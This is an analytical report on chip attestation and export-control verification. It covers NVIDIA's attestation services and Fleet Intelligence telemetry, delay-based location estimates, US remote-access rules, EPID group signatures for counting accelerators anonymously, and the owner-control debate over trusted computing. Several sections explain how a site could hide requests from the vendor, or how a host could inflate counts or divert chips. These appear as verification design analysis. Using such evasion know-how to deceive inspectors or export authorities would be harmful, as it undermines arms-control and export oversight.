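Fleet size is the easiest thing to infer, because if a site sends all its OCSP queries from one address, NVIDIA only has to count the different GPU certificates. Restarts are a little harder to detect. Customers who use confidential computing check a GPU before giving it work, so a request often means that a virtual machine has just started. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers, and each server sends one request to NRAS at start-up. If NVIDIA received all 1,250 requests within an hour, it could conclude that the site had restarted everything, and it could see from the reports whether the drivers had changed.

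The network address belongs to whoever runs the verifier, who may be far from the chip. A tenant who runs nvattest inside a rented virtual machine shows NVIDIA the data centre's address. But if a company in Shenzhen rents a GPU in Malaysia and checks it from its own office, NVIDIA sees a Shenzhen address next to that GPU's identity. An investigator could mistake this for evidence that the chip was smuggled, when the company only had remote access to it.

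### What NVIDIA's terms allow it to collect

Under its September 2026 terms, NVIDIA collects "service metadata, device attestation data and NVIDIA Attestation SDK telemetry" from users of its attestation services. It "may also collect IP address and information about Customer's GPU", including certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. The clause covers the RIM and OCSP services as well as NRAS, so it also applies to customers who compare the measurements themselves but get NVIDIA's data online.

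NVIDIA says it may collect the GPU's "device unique identity key pair". It probably means only the public key in the certificate, since the private key should never leave the chip. If NVIDIA did collect the private key, as the wording literally implies, it could impersonate the GPU.

NVIDIA may use the address and GPU data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for these purposes, but sets no fixed period. It doesn't explain whether "security" covers investigations into smuggling. In its January 2025 terms for free development use, NVIDIA (2025) said it "will" collect the address and the GPU's identity. The newer terms change "will" to "may", but add telemetry from the SDK to the data it may collect.

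### What Fleet Intelligence collects

NVIDIA (2026) announced the general release of Fleet Intelligence on 11 May 2026. A data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to stream readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The operator can view the whole fleet on a dashboard and receive alerts about faults. The service is free to owners and operators of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and to cloud tenants.

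The Fleet Intelligence agent collects readings from the host computer, the GPUs and the connections between them, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, it also collects attestation evidence and sends it to NRAS, which returns a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.

The telemetry probably reveals more than the attestation, because it gives clues about the work a GPU is doing. Several weeks of steady, near-full power across thousands of connected GPUs would suggest a large training run.

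NVIDIA has published the agent's source code and says the agent only reads data and never changes a server's settings. Operators can write sample output to a local file to see what the agent collects. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, adds that the software cannot disable a GPU. Operators can test these claims on their own servers, but they can't see what NVIDIA does with the data after receiving it.

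Reports differ on whether NVIDIA sees where the GPUs are. Jacobs wrote that NVIDIA can see whether its chips appear in regions where US rules forbid them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. NVIDIA hosts the service, so a customer who distrusts the company should assume it can see whatever the agent sends.

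Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This is a serious gap for export enforcement because smugglers have handled many older chips. The nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and related GPUs along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For the H100, a Hopper GPU, the service has to rely on reports from the server's software, which a dishonest operator could alter. The service doesn't support the older A100.

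### Estimating a chip's location from delay

Before the general release, TRT World reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a feature that estimates a GPU's location from its communication delay with NVIDIA's servers. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the general method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. The reply time limits how far away the chip can be, as with the rented GPUs described earlier.

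Suppose a customer says that a GPU is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal in optical fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the GPU within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, and so outside mainland China. A reply after 30 milliseconds doesn't show where the GPU is, because a GPU in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection could also take that long. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside mainland China, but it can't prove that someone has smuggled one in.

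The chip's signing time makes the estimate less precise. If signing takes 5 milliseconds but the verifier can't confirm that, it has to allow for another 500 kilometres. Using more landmarks makes the estimate more precise, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each one.

Whoever runs a landmark server learns the chip's identity and its maximum distance from the server at every test. NVIDIA ran the servers in the feature that TRT World described, but another organisation could run them and check the chips' signatures with NVIDIA's certificates.

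### From an optional tool to a requirement

When NVIDIA first released Fleet Intelligence, Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. NVIDIA has since tied the software to the supply of chips. According to Tom's Hardware, it first required the software for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI accelerators.

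NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company will keep inspecting customers' sites in person. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has given neither a timetable nor the exact method of checking location during audits. It is unclear whether NVIDIA uses delay measurements.

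Three days after the announcement, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing that computers containing its chips had reached China illegally. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied NVIDIA had deliberately diverted chips and said the problem was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

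The requirement gives NVIDIA leverage over companies that want to buy more chips, but less over smugglers. Grunewald says smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears, so it has no future supply to lose. Fleet Intelligence could still help after such a sale, because NVIDIA would know where to send an inspector if a GPU's agent stopped reporting or a buyer never installed one.

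### US rules on remote access and tracking

US export controls began with physical shipments, but a Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026) issued an interim final rule on this kind of remote access, and the rule took effect on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US measure of a chip's computing power. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 GPUs, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips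 Abroad* (2026).

Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers.

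Attestation does little to enforce the remote-access rule. A daily check could show that 1,000 Blackwell GPUs were still in a Malaysian data centre, but not who was renting them. BIS relies instead on records of the data centre's checks on its customers, and it expects suppliers to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. NVIDIA's attestation data could hint at who the tenant was if the tenant's own attestation requests came from a Chinese IP address.

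Congress is also close to requiring some form of tracking by law. The original Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, which quotes the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A vendor might then have to report a suspicious pattern in its request logs.

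Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, the last approval it needed for inclusion. Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland writes that the Commerce Department would have to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Fleet Intelligence might qualify under that wording, since NVIDIA already sells it as an inventory tool.

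NVIDIA and other companies in an industry group earlier objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes NVIDIA's response to proposals for tracking hardware: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." The feasibility objection is harder to defend now that NVIDIA plans to use its own software to establish where customers' chips are. But an operator can remove or alter software, so NVIDIA's plan doesn't show that a tamper-resistant tracker would work.

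### Why the same data worries China

TRT World reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems, and that NVIDIA firmly denies it. A backdoor usually means a hidden way to get into or control a machine. The published descriptions of Fleet Intelligence contain no evidence of one.

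A state can still object to the data that the software sends openly. A US export official wants to know each chip's identity, location and when it last reported. An intelligence service would want the same information about a military computing centre, because it shows where the site is and how fast it is growing. The telemetry would also show how heavily the site is used.

On 30 November, NVIDIA gave Chinese officials another reason for concern. Along with the Fleet Intelligence requirement, it announced a national-security team under a vice president for global intelligence. Its members have worked in government and will deal with the US intelligence community. NVIDIA did not say that the team would see Fleet Intelligence data, but Chinese officials would have no way to confirm that it doesn't.

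A Malaysian cloud company has more reason to report to NVIDIA than a Chinese military site, which would mostly expose itself by reporting. BIS now treats Malaysia as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, so a company there may want a convincing way to prove that it still has its chips.

This matters for the agreement between two states described earlier. Suppose the host had bought 2,000 of its 10,000 accelerators from smugglers. If the inspectors used NVIDIA's online services, declaring all 10,000 could expose the suppliers and lead to revoked certificates. The host would then have a reason to declare only 8,000 and hide the other 2,000 from the inspectorate. The inspectorate would probably get a more honest declaration if it kept the chips' identities from NVIDIA and from export officials. An American inspectorate might find that hard to promise, since its government would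 want to know about the smuggling.

### Hiding requests from the vendor

A cache hides which tenant asked for a check and how often. NVIDIA still sees the cache's address and every certificate whose status the cache refreshes. If the cache refreshed all its OCSP answers every night, NVIDIA would receive a full inventory of the site from one address. If it queried NVIDIA only when a verifier needed an answer, NVIDIA would learn which GPUs someone had checked that day.

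A chipmaker would learn less if companies refreshed its data less often. NVIDIA's November 2025 terms required companies that cached its data for their users to refresh it at least every 24 hours or tell users it was stale. The September 2026 terms have no such deadline, so a cloud provider can now contact NVIDIA less often, but its verifiers then have to accept older revocation responses.

Vendors learn the least from bulk downloads. A vendor that sends someone its whole revocation list, or every RIM, learns only that a computer at a particular IP address requested the data. But NVIDIA's SDK can't use a downloaded revocation list for GPUs. Intel and AMD can't offer all their processors' certificates in bulk, because they issue each one in response to a request that identifies the processor.

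A relay forwards requests so that the vendor sees the relay's address instead of the site's. If the site encrypts each request for the vendor, the relay can't tell which chip it concerns. But the relay's operator and the vendor could match chips to sites by sharing their records. The vendor still sees the chip's identity, which it may be able to trace to the original buyer through sales records. The site would also have to do without an API key, since a key would identify the customer directly. A burst of 1,250 requests would still look like a restart unless the relay delayed them or mixed in requests from other sites.

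The machine under test can fetch the OCSP answers for its own certificates and attach ("staple") them to its evidence. If 50 customers check a GPU in one day, NVIDIA receives one query per certificate instead of 50 and doesn't learn who the customers are. It still learns that the GPU is in use and which address the queries come from. However, NVIDIA's default nonce check would reject a stapled answer. The machine could make a new query with each customer's nonce, but NVIDIA would then receive 50 queries per certificate again.

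None of these methods can hide a chip from a landmark server that measures delay, because a stored reply doesn't show where the chip is now and a relay only adds delay. A state that wanted to prove where its chips are without telling NVIDIA would need another organisation to run the landmarks, and would have to be willing to tell that organisation.

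## Should an attestation identify the chip or only show that it is genuine?

Caches and relays can hide who is checking a chip, but the chip's certificate still identifies it to anyone who sees the evidence. A chip could instead prove only that it is one of many genuine chips. Neither approach suits an inspectorate that has to count 10,000 accelerators, because certificates give it an inventory of the host's hardware, and fully anonymous signatures don't let it tell 10,000 chips from one chip that signed 10,000 times. Some group signatures give each chip a tag that stays the same for an agreed period, so the inspectorate can count chips without learning which ones they are.

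### Direct anonymous attestation

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. The Trusted Computing Group included DAA in version 1.2 of the TPM standard as an alternative to the privacy CA. An issuer creates one public key for a group of TPMs, and each TPM gets its own private key by running a joining protocol with the issuer. The issuer learns which TPM is joining but not its private key. Anyone can then check a TPM's signature with the group's public key.

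Loutfi and Jøsang (2016) write in *Privacy Concerns of TPM 2.0* that DAA failed to be adopted in the field. In *Enhanced Privacy ID*, Brickell and Li (2007) explain that if an attacker extracted a TPM's key and kept it secret, nobody could revoke the key without making the TPM's signatures linkable. They designed EPID, the scheme behind Intel's old attestation service, to fix this. According to Intel's *A Cost-Effective Foundation for End-to-End IoT Security*, manufacturers have issued more than 2.5 billion EPID credentials since 2008.

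### The mathematics of EPID

*Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) describes a version of Enhanced Privacy ID with shorter keys and signatures. It uses mathematical groups in which B^f is easy to compute from B and f, but there is no known feasible way to recover f from B and B^f.

The issuer chooses a secret number γ and publishes w = g₂^γ, along with fixed group elements g₁, g₂, h₁ and h₂. These make up the group's public key. A chip then joins in three steps:

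1. The chip chooses a secret f and a random number y′. It sends the issuer C = h₁^f · h₂^y′ and proves that it knows f and y′. The random y′ prevents the issuer from learning anything about f.
2. The issuer chooses random numbers x and y″, and returns them with A = (g₁ · C · h₂^y″)^(1/(x+γ)).
3. The chip computes y = y′ + y″ and stores A, x, y and f. Together, A, x and y act as the issuer's certificate for a secret that the issuer has never seen.

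The chip can check the certificate with a pairing, a function e that takes one element from each of two groups and lets exponents move between them:

e(A, w · g₂^x) = e(g₁ · h₁^f · h₂^y, g₂)

The left side equals e(A, g₂)^(x+γ), and raising A to the power x + γ cancels the exponent from step 2. Producing a valid A for a new f requires γ, so only the issuer can admit members.

A chip can't show A when it signs, because the issuer would recognise it. It sends T = A · h₂^a instead, with a new random number a each time, and a tag:

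K = B^f

B is a group element called the base. The chip then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a valid certificate behind T and that the certified secret is the same f that produced K. The proof reveals nothing else to the verifier.

For the part of the proof that concerns the tag, the chip picks a random r and computes R = B^r. It hashes R together with B, K, T, the message and the other public values to get a number c, and sends c and s = r + c·f. The verifier computes B^s · K^(−c), which equals B^(r+cf) · B^(−cf) = B^r = R, and confirms that hashing it with the same values gives c. The verifier never sees f because r masks it. The chip proves the rest of the claim in the same way, using the same c, so it can't use one secret for the certificate and another for the tag.

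The signature takes 257 bytes before any revocation proofs, at a security level equivalent to 3,072-bit RSA. The 2007 version takes 2,800 bytes at a somewhat lower security level.

### How the base makes repeats visible

Changing the base B changes each chip's tag. In a toy example, the tag is the remainder after dividing B^f by 23, and one chip has f = 7 while another has f = 4. With B = 2, their tags are 13 and 16. With B = 3, their tags are 2 and 12.

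Anyone who sees 13 twice with base 2 knows that the same chip signed both times. But someone who sees 13 with base 2 and 2 with base 3 can't tell whether the same chip produced both values without finding f. Finding f is easy with numbers this small but infeasible in the groups that EPID uses.

A chip's signatures can't be linked to each other if it picks a new random base for each one, but if the verifier fixes the base, the chip produces the same tag every time. Intel offered both modes in its old attestation service, and a company had to choose one when it registered. In the fixed-base mode, Intel returned a pseudonym made of the base (B) and the tag (K), and two signatures from the same group with the same pseudonym came from the same key. Intel preferred this mode because it protects better against compromised keys. Privacy advocates disliked fixed bases in DAA because a verifier could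 link a user's transactions.

How long the base stays fixed also matters. A permanent base gives each chip a permanent pseudonym, whereas a base that changes every hour would only reveal when a chip attests more than once within the same hour.

### Counting 10,000 accelerators

Suppose the accelerators in the inspected data centre supported EPID. The inspectorate and the host could agree on this base:

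B = Hash("agreement 12, site A, first quarter of 2027")

The inspectorate sends a nonce, and each chip uses this base to sign the nonce along with its attestation report. The inspectorate checks the signatures and counts the different tags. If it receives 10,000 valid signatures but only 9,800 different tags, at least 200 signatures were repeats, so it counts 9,800 chips.

The hash function has to produce a group element directly, so that nobody knows how one quarter's base relates to the next. If anyone knew a number z such that the new base was B^z, they could raise each old tag to the power z and match it with the new one. The host also has to check the base before its chips sign. Otherwise, the inspectorate could reuse last quarter's base and learn which chips were still there.

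The inspectorate learns how many chips signed and which group they belong to. It doesn't learn their serial numbers or whether the same chips were present the previous quarter. This anonymity depends on the group being large. If a manufacturer put all the chips it sold to one buyer in a separate group, the group number would identify the buyer. The attestation report must also leave out serial numbers, since they would identify the chips even if the signatures were anonymous.

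If the base includes the site, a host could count the same chips twice. Each chip has unrelated tags at sites A and B, so the host could use the same 10,000 chips to answer for both. It wouldn't have to move them, because a server at site B could forward the challenges to site A. If the agreement limits the total number of chips, the base should contain only the agreement and the quarter, and the chip should sign the site's name as part of the message. The same chip would then produce the same tag at both sites.

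| Kind of signature | What the inspectorate can count | What stays hidden | What one leaked key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signature with a certificate for each chip | Chips over any period | Nothing about which chip signed | Imitating that chip until someone revokes the key |
| Group signature, random base | Nothing | Which chip signed, and whether it signed before | Imitating any number of chips |
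| Group signature, base fixed by agreement, site and quarter | Chips at one site in one quarter | Which chip signed, and whether it was at another site or there last quarter | Adding one chip to each site's count every quarter |
| Group signature, base fixed by agreement and quarter | Chips across all sites in one quarter | Which chip signed, and whether it was there last quarter | Adding one chip to the total every quarter |

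With a random base, a host could inflate the count without a leaked key by having one honest chip sign 10,000 times. With a fixed base, a host would need 2,000 keys to invent 2,000 chips, unless it had the issuer's secret γ. Anyone with γ could admit any number of false members, just as anyone with a chipmaker's certificate-signing key could certify any number of false chips.

The count also doesn't show where the chips are. The host could divert 2,000 accelerators to a secret site and have them answer from there, or rent 2,000 genuine accelerators abroad for a day. Establishing location would still require delay measurements or visits, and the count omits chips that never sign.

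### Revoking a chip that nobody can identify

A verifier can look up an ordinary certificate's serial number in a revocation list almost instantly, however long the list is. An EPID signature contains no serial number, so the revocation manager (the issuer or another organisation) keeps two lists.

One list contains secrets that attackers have extracted and the manager has found. For each listed secret fᵢ, the verifier computes B^fᵢ and rejects the signature if the result equals K. This takes one exponentiation per entry and no work from the chip. Checking 10,000 signatures with random bases against 100 leaked secrets would take a million exponentiations. If all the signatures use the same base, the verifier can compute the 100 forbidden values of K once, with 100 exponentiations, and compare them with every signature.

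The other list is for cases where the manager has a suspicious signature but not the secret that produced it. It contains pairs (Bᵢ, Kᵢ) copied from such signatures. A chip with secret f has to prove that Kᵢ ≠ Bᵢ^f for every pair, which a chip that made one of the listed signatures can't do. In the basic version of this proof, each entry requires three exponentiations from the chip and two from the verifier. With 100 entries, checking 10,000 accelerators would take the verifier two million exponentiations for revocation alone, compared with 30,000 exponentiations and 10,000 pairings to check the signatures. A batched version of the proof halves the verifier's revocation work, but that work still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

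Extracting a key requires a physical attack, so Brickell and Li expect revocation to be rare and accept this drawback. Swami's *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (2017) is less optimistic. Listing one pair per compromised chip would be enough in principle, but an attacker can keep signing until the manager notices. With random bases, the manager can't tell which suspicious signatures came from the same chip, so it has to list them all. Fixed bases shorten the list because one chip's signatures in a given quarter share one tag.

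EPID also makes it harder for air-gapped sites to recheck stored evidence when newer revocation data arrives. The verifier can check a stored EPID signature against a newer list of leaked secrets, but not against a newer list of suspicious signatures, because the chip's proof covers only the older list.

Revoking a chip by publishing its secret f also lets others identify its past signatures. Anyone with old signatures can compute the chip's tag for each earlier base. An inspectorate that had kept five years of quarterly evidence could use 20 exponentiations to find the quarters in which the chip had signed. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for compromised devices, but it would also affect a host whose chip leaked its key through a manufacturing fault.

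Intel could also revoke a whole EPID group at once. This needs no search, but every honest chip in the group then fails.

### Could the chipmaker still trace a signature?

In theory, even the issuer can't trace an EPID signature to a particular chip. In Brickell and Li's security definition, the attacker takes the issuer's role, setting up the group of chips and running the joining protocol with each one, and must then guess which of two uncompromised chips signed a message. They prove that no practical attacker can do noticeably better than chance, under standard assumptions about the mathematical groups the scheme uses.

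The proof assumes that nobody outside the chip knows f. If a manufacturer kept a secret copy of f for each of a million chips, it could compute B^f for each one and check which result equals K. An ordinary server could do this in minutes. Loutfi and Jøsang criticise the Trusted Computing Group for leaving manufacturers and law enforcement out of its definition of privacy threats, although governments can compel companies to hand over data. They believe that DAA would still let both groups track users, but they don't show how.

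Swami describes how Intel might be able to learn processors' EPID private keys. When a processor joins an EPID group, it sends Intel an encrypted backup of its private key. The encryption key depends on two root keys inside the processor. Intel keeps one and says it doesn't keep the other. Because outsiders can't tell how the processor gets the second, Swami advises assuming that Intel knows every EPID private key. He offers no evidence that it does, but a host state that distrusted the chipmaker would have to plan for that possibility.

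His claim that SGX signatures are never unlinkable is less convincing. His reason is that the first 128 bits of the base name always identify the service provider. Those bits would reveal which company requested the signature, but if the other 128 bits are random, two signatures from the same chip still have unrelated tags.

Corrupt administrators could also violate users' privacy by exploiting the large burden that DAA places on the TPM's host computer, as Smyth, Ryan and Chen showed in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* in 2008. A future quantum computer could recover f from a stored tag and link signatures made decades earlier. *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID* proposes a replacement based on lattice problems instead.

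Cryptographers have also designed a version of DAA that splits the secret between the TPM and the host computer. The tag then depends on both parts, so a chipmaker that kept a copy of the chip's part still couldn't use the tag to trace the chip. This suits a host state that distrusts the chipmaker, because the state controls the computer that holds the other part.

### When identity is worth revealing

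The best argument for identification is that some questions are about particular chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Tracking requires recording chips when they leave the factory and noticing when any go missing. If a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 accelerators and 100 of them later signed attestations from Shenzhen, investigators could use the chips' certificates to trace them back to the sale. Anonymous signatures would show only that the chips were genuine.

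Identification also makes it easier to deal with a leaked key, because inspectors can find the chip, examine it and work out how the attacker got in. If the attacker uses the key while the real chip is also attesting elsewhere, the same identity appears twice. Tags with a common base also reveal this duplication, but only within the quarter.

Double counting is a weaker argument for identification, because a fixed base already prevents it.

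The case for anonymity is stronger when the host has lawful secrets, because quarterly tags disclose the number of chips but not their serial numbers. Tags would also let the host with 2,000 smuggled accelerators declare them without exposing its suppliers. An export-control agency would see that as a defect, but an arms-control inspectorate might accept it in exchange for an accurate count.

Anonymity also limits the vendor's power to single out a customer. A chipmaker with sales records and certificates that identify each chip can revoke only the chips it sold to one state. Whether it can do this under EPID depends on the version. Brickell and Li's 2007 scheme lets the issuer have a particular member revoked, whereas their 2010 scheme requires either the member's leaked secret or a suspicious signature. A host that fears politically motivated revocation should prefer the 2010 rules. The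 chipmaker could still revoke an entire group, but that would also affect its other customers.

Intel's server customers had little use for EPID's anonymity, but a host state under inspection may want it because the verifier is a foreign government.

### Proving that a chip is on a register

Quarterly tags don't stop the host from renting genuine chips abroad to raise the count. The inspectorate needs to know that each tag comes from one of the 10,000 declared chips, but not which one. The two sides could agree on a register of declared chips, and each chip could then prove that it is on it.

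If the chips support EPID, the inspectorate can act as the issuer of a group that contains only the declared chips. Each chip joins once, during a visit. A valid signature then proves that the chip is on the register of declared chips, and signing takes four exponentiations whether the register has 100 entries or a million. The inspectorate sees each chip's identity at enrolment but can't connect it to later signatures. The host must confirm that every chip receives the same group public key, because an inspectorate that secretly created 10,000 groups with one member each could identify the chip behind every signature.

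Today's accelerators can't prove they are genuine without identifying themselves, because they use ordinary signatures and certificates. But the host's software could hide the certificates from the inspectorate. For each chip, it would produce a zero-knowledge proof, for example that it has a report with the inspectorate's nonce and approved measurements, signed by a genuine chip on the register.

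The register could be a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Both sides store that last hash. A tree with 10,000 entries has 14 levels, so proving that an entry belongs to it means proving 14 hash computations. Doubling the number of entries adds one more computation.

Signatures would probably take more computation to prove than hashes. For an H100, the proof would have to cover the signatures on the report, the attestation key's certificate and the identity key's certificate. The host can show the other certificates openly because many chips share them. Covering NVIDIA's signed OCSP answers for the chip's own two certificates as well would bring the total to five hidden signature checks. The host would need one proof per chip per quarter. If each proof took 10 seconds, one server would finish 10,000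 in about 28 hours, which is acceptable for a quarterly count but not for hourly checks.

The chip can't compute B^f, so the tag has to be made another way. At enrolment, the host could choose a secret number for each chip and put its hash in the chip's register entry. The tag would be a hash of the secret number and the quarter, and the proof would show that the tag and the entry were made from the same secret number. A chip that answered twice in a quarter would produce the same tag both times. The inspectorate couldn't link tags from different quarters, and neither could the chipmaker, even if it had kept every chip's private key, because only the host knows the secret numbers.

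None of Intel's, NVIDIA's or AMD's attestation systems for their processors and accelerators includes a register proof of this kind. An inspectorate would have to commission the software, and both sides would have to examine it closely, because a programming error could let the host prove something false or could reveal a serial number. The method also doesn't protect against false keys from the chipmaker unless inspectors physically examine the chips before adding them to the register.

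## Who should control attestation on a machine that someone else owns?

Anonymous signatures can hide which machine produced a report, but they don't let the machine's owner change what the report contains. Since 2002, critics of attestation on personal computers, browsers and phones have made three complaints. First, the machine reports truthfully even when its owner doesn't want it to. Second, one company often decides which software is acceptable. Third, an owner who refuses to attest may lose access to a bank, a website or a job. Local verification helps only with the second complaint, and only in part.

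### Palladium and its critics

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that Intel led, designed the TPM and later became the Trusted Computing Group. In 2002, Microsoft announced a larger project called Palladium. It would have combined a similar chip with changes to the processor, the keyboard and display connections, and Windows, so that the rest of the system couldn't read or alter selected programs as they ran.

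Security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), a longer version of his *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions* (2002), that the technology would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. In one of his examples, Disney's server asks a PC to prove that it is running an approved media player. A chip in the PC certifies the software, and Disney sends the film with a key that the chip releases only to that player. A customer using a player that allowed copying would not get the film.

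Anderson expected the larger effect to come from documents. A law firm with protected files from a thousand clients would need each client's permission to switch to a rival word processor, so Microsoft could raise its prices. Owners could turn the system off, but then they couldn't open their protected files or use their bank accounts, which he thought might be intolerable by 2008. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002), Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, framed the dispute as a question of whose orders a computer should take.

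Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, replied that critics had confused the TCPA chip with Palladium and with copy protection, which he also opposed. Safford worked at IBM but gave his own views. He pointed out that the chip only answers requests, can't stop a program from running, and holds no list of approved software. IBM had not designed its version to resist physical attack by the owner. IBM had also never recorded the chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked, so a stranger could not confirm that a signature came from an IBM chip.

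Safford was describing the chips IBM was selling, whereas Anderson was mostly predicting what companies would build on them. Anderson's predictions largely failed for PCs. Microsoft never released Palladium as a complete system, and in 2008 TPMs from most makers still lacked the certificates a website would have needed to demand attestation. Phones later came closer to what Anderson had predicted.

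### Owner override

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed most of the new hardware, including protected memory and key storage. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he objected to remote attestation because an owner could decline to give a report but could not give a false one. At the time, some banks claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer, which attestation would have prevented.

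*Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed an override that would let a physically present owner make the TPM sign register values of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. Suppose a virus alters the start-up software on a laptop. The virus can't use the override, which requires someone at the machine, so the TPM reports the change and the bank can refuse to connect. An owner who has replaced Windows with Linux can have the TPM report the Windows values and carry on banking. A company could still control its employees' computers because it would hold the owner's credentials.

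Some developers replied that owners didn't need an override because attestation was voluntary. Schoen answered that a choice is worth little if services turn away everyone who declines. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, he also argued that Intel's draft policy contained useful practices but could not prevent abuse, even if owners had to opt in. According to EFF (2004), the Trusted Computing Group had acknowledged in its design principles by October 2004 that TPMs could shift the balance of power within the PC and threaten competition. But the group never adopted an override, and owners still can't choose the values their TPMs report.

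Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Stefan Bechtold pointed out in *Owner Override* (2003) that a service could still lock out rivals under owner override by giving its own program a secret that no other program could unseal. He also thought override would make attestation useless to any service that had to guard against malicious users. He suggested a legal rule instead, under which services would always receive truthful reports but could refuse a machine only for security reasons. He conceded that a company could easily present an anti-competitive refusal as a security measure.

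Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* recounts a precedent for such a rule from American telephone regulation. AT&T once barred customers from connecting equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the regulator let them connect their own, provided it did not harm the network, and answering machines and modems followed. Judging whether an unfamiliar operating system is secure enough for a bank is harder than testing whether a device harms the telephone network.

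### A signed token for every browser

In 2023, Google proposed bringing attestation to the web. Many sites try to detect bots by collecting details of a visitor's browser, which can also identify and track the visitor. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, proposed that an attester, typically the provider of the device's operating system, vouch for the device instead:

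1. The website gives the browser a value tied to the current request, such as a page address and session number.
2. The browser hashes this value together with the site's domain name and passes the hash to the attester.
3. The attester signs a token containing the hash, its own name and a verdict on whether the device is trustworthy.
4. The browser sends the token to the website, whose server checks the signature and the hash, then decides how to treat the visitor.

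Any website could have checked the attester's signature, but not whether the verdict was correct, because the token contained only the verdict and no measurements. Google was still considering whether to also include the browser's identity in the token.

The attester would have replaced one kind of tracking with a new kind of control over users. Wiser (2023) announced the plan in *Intent to Prototype*, addressed to developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. A participant objected that site owners could use it to dictate users' behaviour. Wiser shared the concern and pointed to a possible safeguard called a holdback, in which the platform would act as if it didn't support attestation for a small percentage of device and website combinations, even though the device would have passed.

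Suppose a ticket shop has a million honest visitors, 10,000 of whom use software that no attester approves. If the shop rejects everyone without a token, it loses 1% of its customers, which it may accept. With a 5% holdback, it would also reject 49,500 people with approved devices and lose about 6%. The holdback protects the 10,000 because the shop can't tell them apart from approved customers who have no token.

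Holdbacks would also hide bots, which could send no token. Wiser reported that anti-fraud companies expected less benefit from a system with holdbacks. Rick Byers, another participant in the project, replied that the same problem arises with any browser that lacks the feature, and asked what would happen to someone who wrote a new browser. He also doubted that attestation could identify humans, since a bot could operate the screen, keyboard and mouse of an approved device.

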